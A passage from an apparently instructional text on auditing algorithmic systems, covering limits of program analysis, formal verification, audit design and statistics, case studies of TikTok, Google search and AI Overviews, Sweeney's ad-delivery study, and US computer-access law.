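Suppose, for example, that somebody had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever print the number 13. They could then find out whether any program P ever finishes by writing a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints 13. The new program prints 13 only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. If such a procedure existed,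 a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of whatever the procedure predicted.

The theorem rules out a universal method but allows proofs about particular programs, such as the argument about the program that counts to 60. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and is right whenever it gives a definite answer. The theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a procedure could in principle check them all, but that would again be exhaustive testing, on an even more infeasible scale.

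Rice's theorem is mostly relevant to people who hope for a tool that will establish any property of any software. It has little bearing on explaining a single output, which an auditor can do from a record of the run. It also doesn't show that a team can't know more than any one of its members.

### Software as something people build for a purpose

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that critics make a category error when they say nobody can understand a software system, because they treat the choices of designers and operators as facts about a machine. People build a system for a purpose, and somebody decides that it is good enough to use. That person must have had reasons, and outsiders can ask what they were. When outsiders can't understand a system, Kroll blames the power of those who control it.

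He describes two ways to understand software. One is to study its design by asking what it was for, how its makers set its requirements, and which alternatives they rejected and why. The other is to study its inputs, outputs and effects on the world. An outsider who gets answers about the design can learn a good deal before reading any code, as the Department of Transportation did from American's internal documents.

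Kroll accepts that it is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement at a particular time, but he regards this difficulty as the designers' choice rather than an inevitable result of complexity. Computers are deterministic, and engineers can build even a system that uses randomness so that it can repeat a run exactly. He calls it malpractice if they fail to do this where it matters. He compares them with doctors, who are held to a legal standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome of a treatment.

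Aviation is his best evidence that complex systems can be controlled. Engineers in safety-critical fields begin with invariants, which are properties that must always be true. For example, they might require that a pilot's control always moves the right surface on the plane, and so attach several actuators to that surface in case one fails. They design the plane so that they can establish this property without predicting every flight.

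COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Kroll's account of it shows how much someone can learn about a system without the code. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll says this follows mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. The invented figures below illustrate this. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high-risk are later re-arrested, as are 20% of those rated low-risk.

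| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk, re-arrested | 30 | 15 |
| Rated high-risk, not re-arrested | 20 | 10 |
| Rated low-risk, re-arrested | 10 | 15 |
| Rated low-risk, not re-arrested | 40 | 60 |
| Share of people not re-arrested who were rated high-risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, yet among people who are not re-arrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to have a high-risk rating. ProPublica could show the disparity from outcomes, and others could explain it from a single design requirement. Neither had to predict every score or know how the program calculated it.

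Kroll argues persuasively that a company that chose to put a system into use can't escape blame by saying that nobody understands it. But people can hold a company to account for a system without understanding it, and his argument doesn't show that anyone can predict all the system's outputs. He doesn't claim that anyone can, and he acknowledges mathematical limits on the analysis of software, though he adds that engineers can design systems to get around them.

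Kroll's approach also works better for a new system than for an old one. Advice to keep records during development is little help to someone auditing a system whose engineers didn't keep them ten years ago, and Kroll says that poorly documented development is "remarkably common". Even perfect records of the original design can mislead an auditor once teams use the system for something else, as they did at Facebook.

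Code can also fail to do what its design requires. Dourish mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in widely trusted security software. The design was sound, but the code didn't implement it correctly, which left systems open to attack. Kroll would reply that engineers must test a system against its specification as well as its effects on the world. He is right, but someone still has to establish what the software does.

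### What machine-checked proofs have achieved

The strongest way to do this work is formal verification, in which people write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification and a computer checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core part of an operating system and controls what all the other programs can do. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. Among other things, this rules out kernel crashes and several common kinds of security flaw.

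The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The team had to assume that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) worked correctly, although later research removed the need to trust the compiler.

The seL4 proof is a great achievement, and it shows that people can be certain about a real program. But larger systems would take a prohibitive amount of work. At the same rate, a proof for 10 million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years, and the true figure could well be higher because a large system has more interactions between its parts. The team also designed seL4 with the proof in mind, which supports Kroll's point about design but is little help with older software written without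 such a plan. Still, some small verified components have reached ordinary users, such as the cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs in Firefox and Chrome.

AI can reduce the work of verifying software because it can now write machine-checked proofs. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But somebody must still decide what to prove, and many teams, including some at Facebook, have no separate specification to check their code against. An AI could draft one from the code, but it might copy the code's mistakes into it.

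People who know that a program has a property usually also know why. If AI writes both the program and a long proof about it, people can know for certain that the program has the property even though no individual, nor the team as a whole, can explain why.

Learned components pose a different difficulty because nobody can write an exact specification for "recommend good videos". But engineers can sometimes get a guarantee without one. Suppose a trained model ranks videos, and a short piece of ordinary code then removes every video that its uploader has marked private. To prove that the recommender never shows a private video, someone has to verify that the filter works, that the labels it relies on are correct, and that every recommendation passes through it. The proof doesn't need to cover how the model ranks videos.

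### The understanding an audit needs

An external audit answers a specific question, so the auditor mainly needs to be able to establish whether the system has a particular property. An auditor can find out whether a site shows a job advertisement to fewer women than men without predicting what every visitor will see. Most auditors won't have a proof. They can usually establish such a property only with some confidence, from a sample of what the system does, and even a long run of passed tests can't show that something never happens.

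The other kinds of understanding are sometimes useful. An auditor needs an explanation to say why the advertisement reached fewer women, which may matter to a court or to the engineers who have to fix the problem. The company's teams can help supply one from what they jointly know, if the auditor can get access to them. But ProPublica could report the disparity in COMPAS scores without an explanation or that kind of joint knowledge.

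An auditor can only establish a property that somebody can check. "Is this recommender fair?" doesn't yet describe such a property, because people could agree on everything the recommender does and still disagree about the answer. "Does it show this job advertisement equally often to men and women with the same qualifications?" is much closer, and an auditor could investigate it without understanding most of the system.

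## Framing the question and choosing a method

"The feed harms teenagers" is a serious concern, but like "Is this recommender fair?" it is too vague to check. To turn it into a claim that a test could refute, an auditor has to specify the system, the users, the output, what to compare that output with, and the time period.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, did this for one part of the concern. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data automatically to predict things such as a person's interests. The researchers tested whether TikTok matched advertisements to minors' interests anyway:

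- The system was TikTok's "For You" feed, in a web browser in Germany.
- The users were three test accounts with a stated age of 16 or 17. One had shown an interest in beauty, one in fitness and one in gaming. Each had an adult counterpart.
- The output was the share of advertisements that matched the account's interest.
- The comparison was with accounts of the same age but different interests. If 30% of the beauty account's advertisements were about beauty, what was the share for the fitness and gaming accounts?
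- The period was an hour a day for ten days in December 2025.

If TikTok did not profile minors, the shares should have been about equal. That prediction could fail, so the test was worth running.

The researchers settled on this precise question after reading TikTok's advertising policies and looking through about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some of these influencers promoted products without switching on TikTok's label for commercial content. The DSA counts something as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it, so these videos fell outside the ban. The researchers therefore analysed them separately from advertisements bought through TikTok. The bought advertisements showed no consistent sign of profiling, but 92% of the creators' own promotions shown to the beauty minor were about beauty, against 6% for the other two minors. An auditor who had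 adopted the legal definition without looking at any videos would have missed this difference.

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) calls these two stages the "Sherlock" audit, which is an open-ended investigation, and the "Bobby" audit, which checks one stated claim. In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) note that studies that measure a risk often build on studies that uncovered it. The DSA refers to "systemic risks", which is a very broad term, so *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes that auditors under that law start by writing specific risk scenarios.

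A testable claim is narrower than the concern behind it. TikTok knew these accounts' ages only from the birth dates they gave, so the results don't cover teenagers who lied about theirs. The audit also measured advertising, not harm, and measuring harm would require studying actual teenagers. A change in what people see may have little effect on them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) mentions experiments in 2020 that gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. What those users saw changed substantially, but their attitudes changed little.

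### Whether, how often, what causes it and why

One well-documented case is enough to show that something happens at all. A recording of an unlabelled promotion in a 16-year-old's feed proves that TikTok can show one, and it hardly matters whether the recording came from a test account or a real teenager.

To estimate how often it happens, an auditor needs a sample that resembles the people in question. Records from real users are usually the best an outsider can get, although the users who volunteer them may not be typical. Complete data from the company would be better, if the auditor can trust it. Test accounts are poor evidence here, because the 92% above comes from an account set up to imitate a girl interested only in beauty, but real teenagers have several interests.

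To find a cause, an auditor has to compare cases that differ in only one respect. Test accounts are good for this, and so are experiments in which the company randomly assigns users to different versions. Records of ordinary use rarely allow such a comparison. Ibrahim and Girmay compared the views of pro-Israel and pro-Palestine accounts on TikTok, but the typical pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers and posted mostly in Arabic. A gap in views could therefore have come from follower count, language or politics.

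To explain why a system behaves as it does, an auditor needs its code, documents and staff. Solarova and colleagues, for example, showed that an account's interests affected which promotions it received on TikTok. They couldn't tell whether the recommender classified these videos as promotions, and it may well have treated them like any other beauty videos.

An audit can use real users' accounts to measure an effect and test accounts to look for its cause. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, first measured how much Google personalised its results. They paid 200 volunteers $2 each to let a program run 80 searches from their accounts, while the same searches ran from new accounts at the same time. The volunteers' results differed from the new accounts' results 11.7 percentage points more often than the new accounts' results differed from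 each other. The researchers then looked for the cause with test accounts that differed in one trait, such as age, browser or search history. Only being logged in and the location of the internet connection had a measurable effect.

These data are from 2012 and 2013, so they don't describe Google today, but they show why it helps to have both methods. Many volunteers got results for shops near their homes even though all their searches went through the researchers' connection. Google presumably knew where they lived from their accounts, so a newly created test account could not have reproduced these results.

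### Comparing the methods

The table below draws mainly on two surveys of audit methods, *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) and *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021). The ratings are rough, especially for legal exposure, which varies by country.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control | Legal exposure |
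|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Moderate: each site needs its own program, which may break when the site changes | Real outputs, but usually without a user's history | Good over the queries, little over who seems to be asking | Automated collection often breaks terms of service |
| Test accounts | High: programming, phone numbers for verification, daily supervision | Limited, especially after the first few interactions | High: accounts can differ in a single trait | As for querying, plus the use of false identities |
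| Users' records | High: recruiting people and often paying them | High, if the volunteers resemble other users | Low, unless they follow instructions | Privacy law, and sometimes terms of service |
| Code | High: experts need a lot of time | Low without the data the code runs on | High, if the auditor can run it | Low with permission, but often with a duty of secrecy |
| Granted data | Low once the auditor has access | High, if the data are complete and accurate | Low, unless the company runs an experiment | Low within the agreed conditions |

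No method is best on every count, so the auditor should choose one to suit the question. Finding out what a search engine shows a new visitor doesn't require 200 volunteers, but finding out what teenagers typically see requires real teenagers, and running more test accounts can't replace them. Harpenau and colleagues advise auditors who use data from the company to check that it matches what the site actually displays, unless they have good reason to trust it.

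### How many observations an audit needs

Suppose 10% of the videos in adults' feeds promote diets, and an auditor wants to be able to detect a share of 12% among teenagers. The usual formula for the number of videos needed from each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the groups don't differ, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true shares are 10% and 12%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 20% chance of missing it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that AI models recommend, gives 80% as the typical choice of power.

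The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small difference takes a large sample. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 14,700 videos per group. An auditor who stopped at 1,000 per group would miss a real rise to 12% about 70% of the time. The audit would then probably find no significant difference, whether or not the feed treated teenagers differently.

The TikTok audit has this weakness where it is reassuring. Solarova and colleagues concluded that TikTok's formal advertising complied with the ban, but their three minors' accounts saw only 28 bought advertisements in total, too few to rule out a moderate amount of profiling. Four of the 28 matched the account's interest. The low total is still informative, since the adult fitness account saw about 300 advertisements and its younger counterpart saw none.

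Other claims are that something never happens, for instance that a feed never shows a gambling advertisement to a minor. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. On a service that shows minors ten million advertisements a day, even a 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily.

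The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the auditor would recognise a failure. Real systems break all of these assumptions:

- A site may save its answer to a common question and send everyone the same copy, so 3,000 repetitions could amount to one test.
- If the company is trying out a new version on half its users, and all the tests come from an account with the old version, no number of tests will reveal a fault in the new one.
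- An update the next morning can change the failure rate.
- A company that recognises the auditor's accounts can treat them differently.

### When observations are not independent

Suppose 50 test accounts each see 200 posts. This makes 10,000 observations, but posts in the same feed tend to be alike because the same recommender chose them for the same account. If the correlation between posts within an account is 0.05, statisticians divide the total by what they call the design effect:

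1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

The 10,000 posts are then equivalent to about 900 independent ones. Collecting more posts from the same 50 accounts barely helps, because they can never provide the equivalent of more than 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 independent posts. Adding accounts helps much more, since 10,000 posts spread over 500 accounts, with 20 posts each, are equivalent to about 5,100 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 3,800 independent videos per group from accounts that see 200 each, an auditor would need about 210 accounts in each group.

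This formula assumes that every account sees the same number of posts, that any two posts within an account are equally correlated, and that the accounts don't affect each other or have anything else in common. But the accounts in the TikTok audit saw between 651 and 2,341 videos each, and posts from the same hour are probably more alike than posts from different days. A big news story can also change every feed at once, and then there are fewer independent observations than accounts.

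Ibrahim and Girmay show how badly an audit can go wrong if auditors ignore all this. They investigated whether TikTok secretly limits the reach of some political videos, a practice known as shadow banning. For most of April 2026 they recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they treated each hourly record as independent, the gap in reach between the two sides on Israel and Palestine was statistically significant. If there were no real difference, the probability of a gap this large would have been less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

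But a video's view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as at 2 p.m. The correlation between records of the same video was 0.98 and the design effect was about 180, so the 173,050 records of relevant videos held about as much information as 960 independent videos would. The videos came from a few dozen accounts, and when the researchers used one figure per account, the gap disappeared. They also shuffled the political labels among the accounts at random to remove any real effect of politics. The hourly analysis still found a "significant" gap 95% of the time, while the analysis by account found one about 4% of the time.

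This refutes the evidence for a shadow ban more convincingly than it refutes the ban itself. The audit covered only 25 accounts on Israel and Palestine and 31 on Donald Trump, so it could rule out only very large gaps, in which a random account from one side would have greater reach than a random account from the other about three times in four. Ibrahim and Girmay report this limit, and anyone who finds no effect should do the same.

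Repeated questions to one AI model have the same problem. *The Dice Roll Method* points out that a thousand answers give less information than a thousand independent observations, because they all come from the same system. It recommends mixed models, a statistical method that lets each question or account have its own average instead of treating every answer as unrelated to the rest. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also argues for explicit statistical models of this sort in AI testing.

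### Identical accounts and a pilot run

Two users can get different results for reasons that have nothing to do with who they are. Hannák and colleagues list several for search engines. The index of web pages changes constantly, data centres hold slightly different copies of it, and the search company runs experiments on its users. Earlier searches also affect the results. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, Google added results about Urban Outfitters shops in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after about ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

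They also made all accounts search at the same moment and sent every search to the same Google address. To measure the remaining noise, they included a control pair, two accounts with the same settings that did the same things. Suppose the results of two identical female accounts differ 10% of the time, and those of a male and a female account differ 12% of the time. Gender can then explain only about 2 points, but an auditor without the control pair might attribute all 12 to gender. Several control pairs are better than one, because a single pair gives little idea of how much the noise varies.

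Solarova and colleagues had only one account for each combination of age and interest, so they couldn't measure how much two identical accounts would have differed. This probably doesn't matter for creators' promotions, since noise is very unlikely to produce a gap as large as 92% against 6%, and all six accounts showed a large gap in the same direction. It matters more for smaller differences. The adult fitness account saw fitness products in 19% of its bought advertisements, against 9% for the other adult accounts. The researchers call this difference significant, but their test treats some 300 advertisements from a single account as independent.

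A pilot run is a small rehearsal that lets the auditor estimate the noise and the correlation within accounts, both needed for the calculations above. It can also reveal flaws in the design. Hannák and colleagues' volunteers had to use an unencrypted version of Google, while the new accounts used the encrypted one. In a week-long pilot, the researchers found that this difference had a small effect, which they judged less important than noise. Their figures support that judgment for the order of the results but not for which results appeared, so the type of connection may account for some of the 11.7 points.

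Pilots also help auditors plan for losses. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that only 826 of 1,120 planned test accounts could be deployed because the others failed verification, a loss of 26%. At that rate, an auditor who needs 210 working accounts per group should plan for about 285. If one group fails verification more often than the other, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable, and adding more won't fix that.

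### Fixing the analysis in advance

If none of 20 unrelated traits matters, an auditor who tests each at 5% significance still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result must be significant at 0.25%. To keep 80% power in the diet example, the auditor would then need about 7,300 videos per group instead of 3,800. A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

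Ibrahim and Girmay found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestine accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than accounts on the opposing sides. The difference was significant at the 5% level under the milder correction they used, which covered the three topics tested on that outcome. It narrowly missed that threshold when they corrected for all nine combinations of topic and outcome. They report both results, so readers can see that the finding is plausible but not secure.

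Corrections only cover the tests that an auditor reports. An auditor can also try different measures, time windows or subgroups and report the version that looks best, perhaps without realising that this is a problem. Ibrahim and Girmay analysed their data in 24 ways that they considered defensible, and 19 gave a significant result, though not all in the same direction. To avoid choosing among such results, they had pre-registered their study, which means they wrote down their topics, outcomes and tests before running any tests. They had also decided to count accounts rather than hours. Some registries keep a plan private until the study is finished, so an auditor can pre-register without warning the company.

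Solarova and colleagues began with a fourth topic, politics, but dropped it after collecting the data because the feeds had filled up with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics, which were hard for both their software and the human checkers to classify. The reason was sensible and they disclosed it, but readers have to take it on trust. They could have avoided this by setting a rule in advance, such as dropping any topic on which the software agreed with people less than 80% of the time.

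### Deception and bystanders

A test account, like a fake job application, works only by deceiving the audited party. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that courts have found traditional audit studies legal, despite the ethical problems. Auditors of software can't count on the same treatment, and *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* warns that they may face prosecution whatever they find. Still, deceiving a platform is arguably easier to justify ethically than deceiving a landlord because, as Sandvig and colleagues point out, the extra computing is negligible for a large platform.

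Bystanders are a harder problem. The accounts in the TikTok audit watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their interests. Each like adds to a real creator's total and may lead the recommender to show the video to more people. If the videos are harmful, the audit slightly increases the harm it is studying. Solarova and colleagues kept the number of accounts small for this reason and had an ethics committee approve the project. Sandvig and colleagues called it an open question how much false data an auditor can feed into a platform without disturbing the behaviour under study.

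An auditor can often avoid the problem by choosing a different method. Ibrahim and Girmay read only public view counts and didn't interact with anyone. They also withheld the account names, because a list of public figures and their positions on Israel and Palestine could help someone target those figures. Sandvig and colleagues note that a crowdsourced audit needn't involve deception.

If an audit can't avoid deception, the sample-size calculation is part of its ethical justification. Using too few accounts deceives people and disturbs their feeds without answering the audit's question, while using far more than necessary affects additional bystanders for no benefit.

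## Sending queries and scraping

An auditor can often learn what a system shows to any visitor without using accounts or imitating particular kinds of users. A program opens the site in a clean browser, sends a query, saves the result, and repeats this thousands of times. This was the most common method in Bandy's review.

### The procedure

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Google is more likely to show an AI Overview, the machine-written answer above the ordinary results, when people phrase a search as a question. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared this as part of a larger audit. The steps go in this order:

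1. List the inputs. They took 1,000 questions from a public collection, such as "when was the first cell phone call made".
2. Vary one factor. An AI model rewrote each question as keywords ("first cell phone call"), and two of the researchers checked a sample of its rewritten queries to make sure the topic hadn't changed.
3. Send the queries under the same conditions. All of them went out on 7 and 8 December 2025, as if from a phone in Newark, New Jersey.
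4. Store the raw responses with the time, place and device. If the program that extracts the data turns out to have a bug, the auditor can run a corrected version on the stored pages.
5. Repeat some queries without changing anything, to measure the noise.
6. Compare the versions, and check that they differ by more than the repeats do.

Google showed an AI Overview for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. With 1,000 pairs, that gap is too large to attribute to chance.

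The stored time can matter a great deal. In a separate test of trending searches, Grossman and colleagues sent the query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" hours before the scheduled boxing match. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of the several sources it cited, a post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

### Official interfaces and the pages users see

Many companies offer an official API that returns data in a tidy form. Using it saves work, and the company permits it. But the company decides who may use the API and what data it returns. Harpenau and colleagues point out that this can be more or less than the site displays. If auditors have to register for access, the company also learns who they are.

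Grossman and colleagues used an official API to question Gemini, Google's chatbot. They switched on web search, switched off the mode for complex reasoning and added no instructions of their own. Gemini couldn't answer "lunch spots near me" because the API didn't give it a location. Their results therefore describe the model that software developers reach through the API, which may differ from what people see in the Gemini app.

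Collecting the pages themselves gets closer to what users see, but it is fiddly. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in the spring of 2026. Because Google keeps changing the code of its results page, their program looked for a small icon beside the words "AI Overview" rather than a fixed place on the page. It then clicked "Show more" to reveal the full text. The researchers left out seven pages whose code contained a message, hidden from users, saying that no AI Overview was available.

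Auditors can also buy results that another company has scraped. For Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews, Grossman and colleagues used SerpApi, which scrapes search engines and sells the results through its own API. This is convenient, but the auditor then depends on SerpApi's methods. To check them, one of the researchers ran 100 queries in a signed-in browser while SerpApi ran the same ones. The browser's lists of sources matched SerpApi's about as well as two SerpApi lists matched each other. One person's browser can't represent every user's, but the check makes a gross error unlikely.

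### Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements

In 2012, a search for Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record, although she didn't. The advertiser was Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records about people. Searches for several women called Kristen brought up no Instant Checkmate advertisements, even though two of them had arrest records in the company's database.

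In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. Google showed these advertisements only when a search matched the exact full name the advertiser had chosen, so she collected 2,184 full names of real people, for example by searching for "Ebony PhD". Where she could find photographs, 88% of the people with Black-identifying names looked Black and 96% of those with white-identifying names looked white.

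Between 24 September and 23 October 2012 she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the news site Reuters, which carried advertisements supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's cookies and stored pages each time. These are the results for Instant Checkmate's advertisements:

| Site | First names | Advertisements | Suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
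| Reuters | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

If race made no difference, a gap as large as the one on Reuters would appear less than once in 1,000 studies. In *AI Auditing*, a university lecture, Head and Metaxa say Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest for Black-sounding names. That figure is 60 divided by 48, so it covers only searches on one site where one advertiser's advertisement appeared.

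The percentages leave out how often the advertisements appeared. On Google, Sweeney found about 40 arrest advertisements per 100 Black-identifying names and only 4 per 100 white-identifying ones. This gap looks much larger, but it is harder to interpret. Thirteen of the 31 white-identifying first names drew no public-records advertisement from any company on Google. Sweeney spread her searches over different days, machines and parts of the country, and she doesn't describe searching for matched names at the same time, so some of the gap could come from when and where she searched.

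Her significance test also treats all 1,126 advertisements on Reuters as independent, although people with the same first name tended to get similar advertisements. For example, 81% of the advertisements for people called Dustin suggested an arrest, the highest share for any white-identifying name. Counting each first name once gives an average share of 59% for black-identifying names and 47% for white-identifying names. By a standard t-test, a gap of that size would arise by chance about six times in 1,000, so the finding still holds, though the evidence is weaker than it first looked.

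Searching for each name once doesn't show how much the advertisements vary between searches for the same name, but 62 full names appeared twice in the list by accident. When Sweeney compared the two searches on Reuters, 37 of these names had different advertisements, 7 had the same one and 18 had none. A single search therefore reveals little about any one person's name, even though the average over hundreds of names is informative.

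The study couldn't settle the cause. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same name, and Google's software would gradually favour whichever text people clicked on most. Sweeney lists several explanations:

- Instant Checkmate may have supplied more arrest texts for Black-identifying names.
- It may have supplied the same texts for everyone, and the public may have clicked on the arrest versions more often beside Black-identifying names.
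- Google stored some advertisements in advance to deliver them faster, which may have favoured texts it had already loaded.
- Several of these may have worked together.

Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney that they gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. Even if they did, the company's choices could still be a cause. Sweeney used real people's names, so the last names varied along with the first names, and a rule based only on last names could produce a racial gap if some last names are more common among Black people. Instant Checkmate's instructions to Google and Google's record of clicks could have narrowed down the explanations, but more searches would not have revealed either.

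### An audit of Google's AI answers

The full audit by Grossman and colleagues used 11,500 queries to test whether Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini rely on the same websites, and found that they mostly don't. On average, only 18% of the sources that appeared in either the ordinary results or the AI Overview for a query appeared in both.

To measure the noise, the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice at the same time. Two AI Overviews for the same query shared 66% of their sources, and two sets of ordinary results shared 78%, so noise can't explain a figure as low as 18%.

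They also tested what happened when they changed the city, the device or a trivial detail of the wording, such as "what's" for "what is". The table gives the similarity between the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the sources at the top:

| What changed | AI Overviews | Ordinary results | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| City | 0.68 | 0.84 | not tested |
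| Phone or desktop | 0.53 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Trivial wording | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Switching from a phone to a desktop computer changed the results a lot, while moving from Newark to Austin had little effect. An auditor who sent one group's queries from a phone and the other's from a laptop could easily mistake a device effect for discrimination. Gemini's lists differed so much between identical queries that changing the wording added almost no further variation.

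The noise can also vary within one system. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, found that repeated queries returned much less consistent sources for small communities than for large ones. An auditor who tested only large communities would overestimate the system's stability.

Grossman and colleagues, like Sweeney, found a pattern they couldn't fully explain. AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to cite websites that block a crawler Google uses for its AI products, although Google says that blocking it doesn't affect AI Overviews. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for a site's popularity and subject, but sites that block the crawler may differ from other sites in ways they didn't measure.

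### What goes wrong

The choice of queries can determine the answer. Recent audits give very different figures for how often Google shows an AI Overview:

| Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Trending searches, December 2025 (Grossman and colleagues) | 8.1% |
| Trending searches, spring 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% |
| Shopping keywords (Grossman and colleagues) | 17.4% |
| Searches by real users (Grossman and colleagues) | 51.5% |
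| Complex questions from Reddit (Grossman and colleagues) | 94.6% |

These figures don't contradict each other, but only the 51.5% comes close to what people ordinarily see, and even the searches behind it come from a collection published in 2020. Auditors who make up their own queries tend to write full, careful questions, which are the kind that trigger AI Overviews.

Sites also try to block programs. Xu and colleagues removed the signal that identifies a browser as controlled by a program, and had their program type each search one character at a time with random pauses. When Google asked for proof that a human was searching, they put the query back in the queue, up to 20 times, rather than try to get past the test. If a site blocks some kinds of query more than others, the ones that get through are not a fair sample.

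Request limits also slow down data collection. With the 11-minute gaps that Hannák and colleagues left between searches, a single machine would need about 88 days to run 11,500 queries, and Google might change during that time. Spreading the work over many machines solves this, but the machines have to be comparable.

A fresh browser doesn't make a query neutral either, because the site still receives an internet address, which reveals a rough location, and can usually tell a phone from a computer. Auditors sometimes route queries through a server in another city, but *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) warns that Google's results may not reflect the server's location accurately. The study instead gave the browser precise coordinates in five American cities. For its questions about pregnancy and baby care, AI Overviews appeared about equally often in all five, between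 90.7% and 92.6% of the time.

Finally, pages change while the auditor is still collecting them. Xu and colleagues checked whether the sources that AI Overviews cited supported its claims. Overall, 89% of the claims passed, but only 48% did in the climate category, where most searches were about the weather. The program often fetched the cited forecasts hours or days later, when the temperatures had changed, so correct answers looked like errors. The researchers found this by investigating the unusually low climate score. A similar fault affecting all subjects equally would have been much harder to notice.

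### The law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The computer's owner can also sue for certain losses. For years auditors feared that breaking a website's terms of service might be a crime under this law.

In 2016 Christian Sandvig, the lead author of the 2014 paper on audit designs, and several other researchers sued the US government over it. They wanted to test job and housing sites for discrimination by scraping them and using false accounts. The case produced two main rulings, both by Judge John Bates in Washington:

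- In 2018, when the case was called *Sandvig v. Sessions*, he let part of it go ahead. He thought that scraping public pages fell outside the CFAA but that creating false accounts could fall within it. Two of the researchers could therefore argue that the First Amendment protected their plan.
- In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, he decided that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't a crime under the CFAA. The plan was therefore legal under that law, and he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects audits.

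A ruling by one district judge doesn't bind other courts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a Georgia police officer hadn't violated the CFAA when he looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court reasoned that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and the officer was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. But the Court left open whether a contract can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

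In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites against the sites' terms. This helps auditors, but a later administration can change the policy.

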